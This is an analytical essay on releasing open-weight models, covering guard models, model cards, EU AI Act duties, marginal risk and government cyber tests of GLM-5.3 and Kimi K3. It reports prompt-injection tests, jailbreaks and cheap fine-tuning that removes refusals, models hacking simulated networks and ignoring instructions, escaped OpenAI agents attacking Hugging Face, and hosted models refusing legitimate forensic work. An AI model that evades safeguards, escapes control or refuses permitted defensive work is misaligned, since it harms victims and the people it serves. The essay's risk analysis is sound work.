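The text under review can also contain instructions meant to influence the guard. The policy goes in the system message and the text in the user message. OpenAI tested conflicts between the two with user messages meant to make the model write "access granted" against the system message's instructions. These attempts failed 72.8% of the time against the larger safeguard model and 51.2% against the smaller one, lower than the 78.0% and 63.9% for the gpt-oss models they came from. These were chat tests, so they don't measure how often a hidden instruction would change a label. Operators can measure this by adding such instructions to texts that the guard already flags.

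OpenAI describes the models as slow and demanding to run but gives no delay in seconds or price per request. The best indication of how much computing they need is that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the total in some of the company's recent launches. To save time, OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out the content that needs review. It also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user continues, which avoids a delay but may let a harmful answer reach the user before the check finishes. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than these models, so a large service with a stable policy may do better to train its own.

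Several open alternatives now exist. *UniGuard* (2026) introduces a guard with only 0.6 billion parameters and compares it with Qwen3Guard for general filtering, PolicyGuard and DynaGuard for written policies, and AgentDoG for records of tool use. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard whose risk categories operators can change without retraining, and *SingGuard* (2026) describes one that applies adjustable policies to images as well as text. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that reasoning guards for images often took much longer but were not correspondingly better at following a changed policy.

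### False alarms and misses over 100,000 requests

Even accurate checks make many mistakes on a busy service. Suppose, using invented rates, that a service receives 100,000 requests, 1,000 of them harmful.

| Stage | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 1,980 of 99,000 (2%) |
| Model's own refusals | 80 of 100 (80%) | 970 of 97,020 (1%) |
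| Output check | 14 of 20 (70%) | 480 of 96,050 (0.5%) |
| Total | 994 | 3,430 |

Only six harmful requests succeed, but the service also blocks about 3.5% of harmless requests. More than three-quarters of the requests it blocks are harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common.

Adding a slower guard can reduce the false alarms. The input check flags 2,880 requests, less than 3% of the total, so the operator could have gpt-oss-safeguard review only those. If the review cleared 80% of the false alarms and wrongly cleared 5% of the flagged harmful requests, 1,584 more harmless requests would reach the model, along with 45 more harmful ones.

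The figure of six is probably too optimistic because it assumes that each stage does as well on the requests the previous stage missed as it does on others. A disguise that fools the input check may also fool the model and the output check. If the model refused only half of the 100 requests that reached it, and the output check caught only 30% of the rest, 35 would succeed.

Like Concordia AI's guarded results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, these numbers apply only when the model is served with guardrails. When someone runs the weights alone, the only safeguard is the model's own refusals. If the model refuses 80% of the 1,000 harmful requests, the other 200 would succeed. After fine-tuning that removes the refusals, nearly all 1,000 could succeed.

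A developer can still make the guarded setup the default, so that operators have to deliberately choose to run the model without a filter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that fixes reach only the operators who adopt them. The developer should therefore also number its releases and give operators a way to receive notices about new failures.

### What a model card should disclose

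A model card is the document a developer publishes to describe a model. If the model is only partly safety-tuned, the card should let an operator work out which protections to add. The entries here are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Safety training done | One round of fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful and 900 harmless requests, all single messages in English |
| Safety training not done | Nothing on jailbreaks, long conversations or tool use |
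| Test conditions | 300 direct requests, three attempts each, no system prompt, reasoning on; a judge model graded traces and answers, and people read everything it flagged |
| Results | At least one harmful response to 36 requests (12%) without guardrails and to 9 (3%) with the supplied guard |
| Known failures | Often complies when a user splits a harmful request across several messages |
| Unsuitable uses | Counselling; unsupervised agents with access to email or payments |
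| Contact | A monitored address for reporting failures |

The model card should list the training that the developer didn't do, because an operator may otherwise take the omission as a sign that the model is safe. The results should include both figures, since a card that gave only the 3% would mislead anyone who runs the weights alone. The developer should describe known failures by type and effect but leave out the prompts that cause them, because attackers also read model cards.

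The QwQ-32B-Preview card is thin because its general warning doesn't help an operator choose a filter. OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard is a much fuller card. OpenAI advises against using these models as chatbots but reports how they behave in that role, because anyone can use open weights that way. It compares the models with the original gpt-oss models category by category. It also explains that it relied on its earlier worst-case tests of gpt-oss because it added no biological or cybersecurity data.

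This detail lets readers disagree with OpenAI's summary. OpenAI describes some results on its harder chat tests as "minor degradations", but the larger model's rate of unsafe responses in the self-harm intent category rose from 5.0% to 13.6%, a large change for a model whose extra training was for classification.

In the report, OpenAI does not state how many prompts its safety tests used, give separate rates for false alarms and misses, or provide a contact for reporting failures. One table also gives two columns the same model name. The comparison is a little unfair to Qwen, whose model was an experimental preview, but a short table of failures would have taken little work and given operators much more information than a general warning.

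### What EU law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Offering it for download counts. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose, with some exceptions, if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, or steps of arithmetic. A common estimate is:

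Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 32 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, well over the line.

The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the law as of 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), from the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes amendments that had taken effect by then. The exemption for open-source models remained after them. The table combines Article 53 with the duties in the FAQ.

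| Duty | Exempt open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies building on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Run adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | Yes |

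To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model without payment. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) rule out research-only licences and licences that require companies with many users to get separate permission, but allow proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

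Under the guidelines, the published information should also cover the model's capabilities and limitations, so a card with very little detail could put the exemption at risk. But the law does not require an exempt provider to publish an attack success rate, and most of a good safety card is voluntary.

The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which the law presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. A model trained on 6 trillion tokens would need about 280 billion parameters to reach that threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, but may argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk.

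These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies that build on a model can report its provider through a channel described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Penalties can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a model recalled from the market, but this can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

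People who modify a model rarely take on these duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they become providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The suggested test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that but might still greatly increase the risk. Because the guidelines are not legally binding and leave individual cases open, it is unclear whether someone who removed the refusals would count as a provider.

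## Deciding whether to release the weights

Before deciding whether to release a model's weights, a developer should know how often the model refuses harmful requests, how dangerous it becomes after hostile fine-tuning, and which guardrails the developer can release with it. None of these results is enough alone. For example, the refusal rate doesn't establish how much damage a model could do, because a model with weak refusals may not be capable enough to do much, and skilled people can remove even excellent refusals.

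### How capability and refusals combine

A simple formula shows how the two interact:

Added harm = attempts × chance of getting the model's help × rise in the chance of success

The number of extra successful attacks in a year is the number of attempts to cause a particular kind of harm, multiplied by the chance of getting help from the model and by how much that help raises the chance of success. The chance of getting help depends on the model's refusals and how easily people can get round them. The rise in the chance of success depends on the model's capability.

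The numbers in this table are invented. Casual users try often, but they have little skill and use the model unmodified. Determined users are few, but they can alter the weights.

| | Casual users | Determined users |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in a year | 100,000 | 200 |
| Chance of help, weak refusals | 60% | 100% |
| Chance of help, strong refusals | 5% | 95% |
| Rise in the chance of success | 0.01 points | 5 points |
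| Extra successes, weak refusals | 6 | 10 |
| Extra successes, strong refusals | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Extra successes, strong refusals and twice the rise | 1 | 19 |

Strengthening the refusals prevents 5.5 of the six extra successes among casual users, but only 0.5 among determined users. If the model adds twice as much to an attacker's chances, nearly all of the increase in successes comes from determined users. A very capable model that refuses well (20 extra successes in total) can therefore be a riskier release than a less capable one that refuses badly (16).

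The two groups overlap somewhat, because a casual user can download a copy that someone else has modified. If one in ten casual users did this, the group's chance of getting help from the strongly refusing model would rise from 5% to 14.5%, and the number of extra successes would rise from 0.5 to about 1.5.

Greater capability can also reduce the skill an attack requires. If a model could carry out most of an attack by itself, it might raise casual users' success rate by 0.5 of a percentage point instead of 0.01. It would then add 25 successes among casual users, even with strong refusals. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that security researchers already had a similar worry in June 2026, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that cost about half as much to run as closed models with similar agentic abilities.

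Nobody knows these quantities well enough to calculate a trustworthy total for a real model. The formula is more useful for identifying which ones a decision depends on. For example, a developer who justifies release mainly by a low attack success rate has mostly addressed the risk from casual users.

### Comparing a model with those already open

How much a release raises an attacker's chance of success also depends on what the attacker would otherwise have used. Suppose the best existing open model already raises that chance by four percentage points and the new one raises it by five. Releasing the new model adds one point, so the 200 attempts produce two extra successes instead of ten. The increase over what existing models already allow is called marginal risk.

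Meta used this standard for Code World Model, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters that writes and reasons about code. For its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta tested the model and three others that anyone could already download on their knowledge of cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and on their ability to hack. The table shows the cybersecurity results. In the hacking exercises, each model had ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at every task.

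| Test | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | 63.6% | 70.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| Public hacking exercises solved, out of 40 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Practice machines fully taken over, out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Private software-exploitation tasks solved, out of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Code World Model also did no better than the other models in chemistry and biology. Meta rated its risk "moderate", concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risks, and published the weights.

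Releasing the weights was probably the right decision for a model this far from the frontier. The most reassuring result, which doesn't depend on the comparison, is that Code World Model failed to take over any of the ten practice machines, even though Meta told it what kinds of flaws they contained and supplied the result of any intermediate step it failed. Meta's policy for dangerous capabilities covers much harder tasks, such as breaking into a well-protected company network without human help.

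The comparison itself is weaker. Solving 10 exercises out of 40 is compatible with a true success rate from 14% to 40%, so the test could easily have missed a moderate improvement over the other models. Meta also gave the models only basic tools. It did no malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, which excludes the people whom refusals would hinder least. Meta acknowledges this gap and intends to explore malicious fine-tuning, which OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

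#### How small steps add up

Wallace and colleagues' warning about a series of small improvements applies to any standard based only on marginal risk. If every developer may release a model up to 10% more dangerous than the best one already open, the eighth release can be more than twice as dangerous as the original model (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14).

Recent hacking scores show how quickly a baseline can move. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used it to score GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June 2026, at 24% and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, announced in July, at 32% (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that CAISI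 scored GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, at 61.1%.

Kimi K3 scored eight points higher than GLM-5.2, an improvement that a developer might reasonably have called small. GLM-5.3 scored 29 points higher than Kimi K3, but 37 points higher than GLM-5.2, which had been the best open model only two months before. The scores may not be perfectly comparable, because CAISI's tests of Kimi K3 were preliminary, but they show a clear upward trend.

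A developer can guard against this by also comparing each new model with the best open model on a fixed date, such as a year earlier. This shows how much a series of releases has added together, whereas the comparison with the latest model estimates only what the new release adds. The developer still needs an absolute limit alongside both comparisons.

### GLM-5.3

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model near the frontier, but held back its weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it wanted time to test and strengthen the controls. Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* adds that Z.ai initially limited the most sensitive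 functions to these partners and to users whose identity it had verified.

Z.ai published the weights on August 28 and was unusually open about the danger. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model card has a section headed "Emergent Cyber Capability", in which Z.ai says that the model's cyber abilities developed faster than expected and improved most in the later stages of an attack. "Emergent" is slightly misleading, since Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise. Z.ai may have wanted a better defensive tool, but the training also made the model better at attacks. Other developers who train for the same purpose should expect the same result.

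#### What the protections covered

Z.ai said it screens risky requests, monitors the model's work, and trains the model to reject malicious tasks. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a governance researcher at Concordia AI says that, to their knowledge, Z.ai is the first Chinese lab to publicly justify delaying open weights on safety grounds. The researcher takes this as a sign that risk management in China is becoming more sophisticated.

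That is fair praise, but only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights.

Researchers at Anthropic, which sells the closed Claude models, tested those refusals. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the refusals between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They describe GLM-5.3 as "released without meaningful safeguards".

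The range mixes two different weaknesses. The technique behind the 64% figure needs no special access, so Anthropic could also try it on Claude, which refused. The 64% figure reflects a real failure of Z.ai's safety training, although Vonk's account reports only 50 trials for each variant, which makes any true rate from about 50% to 76% plausible. The higher figures come from techniques that require control over the model's reasoning or its weights, which Claude's users don't have. Those techniques would probably succeed against almost any open-weight model, since all 21 that Hossain and colleagues attacked became highly compliant. The higher figures are therefore much more an argument against releasing a model this capable than a criticism of how Z.ai trained it.

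Vonk also reports that Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove the refusals from the weights, and that a team that had done it before might need perhaps $1,200. Afterwards the model refused only 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, compared with more than 90% before, and did just as well on science questions. Other people had put modified versions online within days of the release. In the risk formula, a determined user can spend a few thousand dollars to raise their chance of getting help from under 10% to around 90% or more, and a casual user can then use the modified model for free.

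#### How capable it was

CAISI published its assessment on September 17, and Anthropic followed on September 29. The table compares their results with Z.ai's, using figures from Vonk, KIberblick and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | Z.ai | 84.5% | Claude Fable 5: 83.8% |
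| ExploitBench | Z.ai | 54.4% | Claude Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| ExploitBench | CAISI | 61.1% | Best US score: 100% |
| ExploitGym (exploiting flaws) | CAISI | 9.4% | Best US score: 44.4% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits only | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 (14%) |
| Taking control of open-source programs | Anthropic | 4% | Claude Mythos Preview: 6% |

The same model scored from 12% to 61% on one benchmark. Most of that difference probably comes from how the attempts were scored. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial progress, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits across all attempts.

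The two assessments can both be right, because they compare GLM-5.3 with models from different times. CAISI found it clearly weaker than the best US models available by September and put it about four months behind. Anthropic found it almost as good as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in the spring and judged too dangerous for general release. A model that nearly matches the spring's best in August is about four months behind. CAISI also called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date".

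Anthropic's researchers also worked with the models directly. In one session, GLM-5.3 spent a day looking for flaws in a popular browser, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. These sessions show that the models can save an expert a lot of time. They are weaker evidence of how much the models would help beginners, because the experts directing them knew which targets to try.

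The security firm Irregular, a third party, reached a similar overall judgement. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, and repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

#### Weighing the two companies' accounts

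Anthropic has a commercial interest in concluding that powerful models should stay closed, because GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk points out that Anthropic ends its report by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors and never mentions Z.ai's two-week delay. But CAISI has no model to sell, and its findings support the main claim about capability. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that the model can help defenders.

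Z.ai deserves credit for disclosing the danger, delaying the weights and giving defenders early access. Its account is weakest on whether the delay achieved anything. Z.ai announced that the delay would last about two weeks before it had finished the extra testing, and setting a schedule in advance leaves little room to change the plan if the results are bad. The model's eventual refusals also failed under an attack that required no access to the weights. Another round of red-teaming and retraining can reduce that kind of weakness.

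Comparing GLM-5.3 with existing models doesn't justify releasing its weights either. When Z.ai published them, the model was far better at exploiting flaws than any other open model that CAISI had tested, so the release was a large increase in risk by the marginal-risk standard that Meta used.

### Government tests of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3 had weaker protections than GLM-5.3 but was also less capable. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, four days before its weights were due. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks the evaluators set. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models.

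The gap was even larger at the most dangerous stage, where a model runs code of its choice on the target. Kimi K3 reached this stage in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average. If Kimi K3 had performed as well as GLM-5.3 did in Anthropic's tests, it would have reached this stage in about five.

Kimi K3 did better in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete all 32 steps of the attack. It averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, and finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The average alone would have hidden that success, which matters because an attacker who can make ten attempts needs only one to work. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a success there does not mean that the model could break into a well-run company.

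The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability. That is the right way to compare capability, but it understates Kimi K3's importance. The public could use the US models only with safeguards on, but anyone would soon be able to download Kimi K3, which had not refused the attacks even with its safeguards on. A weaker model that doesn't refuse may be more useful to someone who can't get past Claude's filters.

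#### How far open models trail

AISI tracks how long open-weight models take to match the hacking ability of closed models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is consistent with that estimate. GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, but its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2 from the previous December. It was therefore about four months behind in hacking and about six months behind overall.

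In December, AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with better security. The simplest, Doing Life, had antivirus software on every machine and no weak login methods. In *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, Martin (2026) reports the results alongside those of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts access to.

| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
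|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded | 2 of 10 attempts succeeded |
| A harder version of Doing Life | One success | No success, but came close |
| Zero Energy | No success | No success |

Ten attempts are far too few to show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is the better model, but they support AISI's conclusion that the two are comparable. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. The model was this capable even though Moonshot had removed security data from its later training.

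Kimi K3.1 Pro also refused none of the tasks. Faisal (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that AISI tested it as released, through an API, but had to disable the safeguards on Mythos 5. FAR.AI had found that the same model complied with only 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly. A low compliance rate on written requests is evidently a poor guide to what a model will do when someone gives it tools and a network to attack. AISI's tasks may have looked like legitimate security exercises, but an attacker can also make a real target look like an exercise.

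Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, four months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5, and the weights followed in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has "broadly held". Risk can still grow rapidly while the lag stays constant, because open models make the same jumps in capability as closed models a few months later. The closed models of spring 2026 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen.

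*UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest network AISI has built. An open model that can do the same would arrive between April and July 2027, assuming it follows four to seven months after December 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects the capabilities of today's best closed models to be available in open weights in 2027. Such forecasts assume that developers keep publishing their best models, which laws, export controls or a serious incident could change.

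### The case for openness

A release can also prevent harm, because defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) says GLM-5.3 could benefit companies that want a cheaper way to search their systems for flaws. Z.ai launched the model alongside OpenVuln, a service that scans code for such flaws.

In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face, the site where many developers share open-weight models. That month, Hugging Face needed help with forensic work, which means reconstructing what an intruder did from the traces left behind. The hosted models it tried refused, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. The refusals are understandable, since evidence of a break-in is full of attack code and a filter may not be able to tell the investigator from the intruder, but they came when the victim urgently needed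 help.

This is a strong argument for giving defenders access to capable models that will do security work, but a weaker one for publishing weights, because a company that hosts a closed model could approve known defenders in advance. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both make organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. However, registration helps only defenders who register before an emergency and whom the company approves.

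A government or provider can also cut off access to a hosted model, but nobody can withdraw a model that people already have on their own servers. Martin reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos. In December, Anthropic announced that it would block every customer from using Claude for work on breaking encryption. Both decisions may have had good reasons, but a hospital in another country or a researcher who tests encryption had no say in them.

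A more pessimistic argument for openness comes from a commentator in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, who calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". The commentator wants governments to put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their own and companies' systems. A capability that one company withholds tends to appear openly within months, which supports part of this argument. Better security is also worth having whether or not developers release their weights.

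Delaying a release can still be useful even if the capability will eventually spread. Anthropic gave selected defenders a head start in the months after it announced Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. If it had published the weights immediately, attackers could have started looking for flaws the same day. It is also odd for a leading open-weight developer to treat the spread of a capability as inevitable, because its own release is one of the main ways it spreads.

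### Full, delayed, staged and withheld release

A developer has more options than publishing the weights immediately or never. The table compares four, which a release can combine, as GLM-5.3's did.

| Option | Example | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full: weights available at launch | Code World Model | Everyone can use and inspect the model immediately | No chance to correct a mistake |
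| Delayed: weights follow after a set time or test | GLM-5.3, two weeks | Time to test the model and warn defenders | Achieves little if the results can't change the plan |
| Staged: access widens from trusted users to the public | GLM-5.3's early access for security partners | Defenders can start before attackers | Someone has to decide whom to trust, and the last stage is irreversible |
| Withheld: access only through the developer | Claude Mythos Preview | The developer can monitor use, fix faults and close accounts | Users depend on the developer, and an open equivalent may appear anyway |

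Delaying a release does very little good by itself. In the invented example, the more capable model with strong refusals added 20 successful attacks a year, so a two-week delay would avoid less than one. If defenders used the delay to fix enough flaws to cut the model's usefulness to attackers by a quarter, they would prevent another five attacks every year. Fixing software can take much longer than two weeks, so a delay of several months is likely to be far more useful than a short one, if defenders have access to the model during that time.

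A delay also gives outsiders time to test the model. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 before its weights were due, when Moonshot could still have acted on it. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared 20 days after the weights, and AISI published its tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro the month after Moonshot released that model's weights. Those later assessments could warn defenders but came too late to influence the releases.

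For a reasoning model with only preliminary safety alignment, the first question is how capable it is after hostile fine-tuning. A full release is reasonable if the fine-tuned version is well below both the developer's absolute limits and the best open models. Code World Model seemed to be well below both before any such fine-tuning. More safety tuning is still worthwhile for casual users, and a clear model card matters more than delaying the release.

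If the modified version would set a new record among open models but stay below the absolute limits, the developer should stage the release. It can offer the model through its own guarded service and finish the safety tuning while outside testers and defenders work with the model. It should announce in advance which results would allow it to release the weights, without promising a date.

If the modified version would cross an absolute limit, further safety tuning will not solve the problem, because the people who pose the greatest risk at that level can remove it. The developer should withhold the weights, at least until defences have improved enough to make the same abilities much less dangerous. It could still publish a smaller model, or one pretrained without the dangerous material, though it would have to test that model from scratch. If someone else released a comparable open model,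 releasing the original would add less risk, but the absolute limit would still apply.
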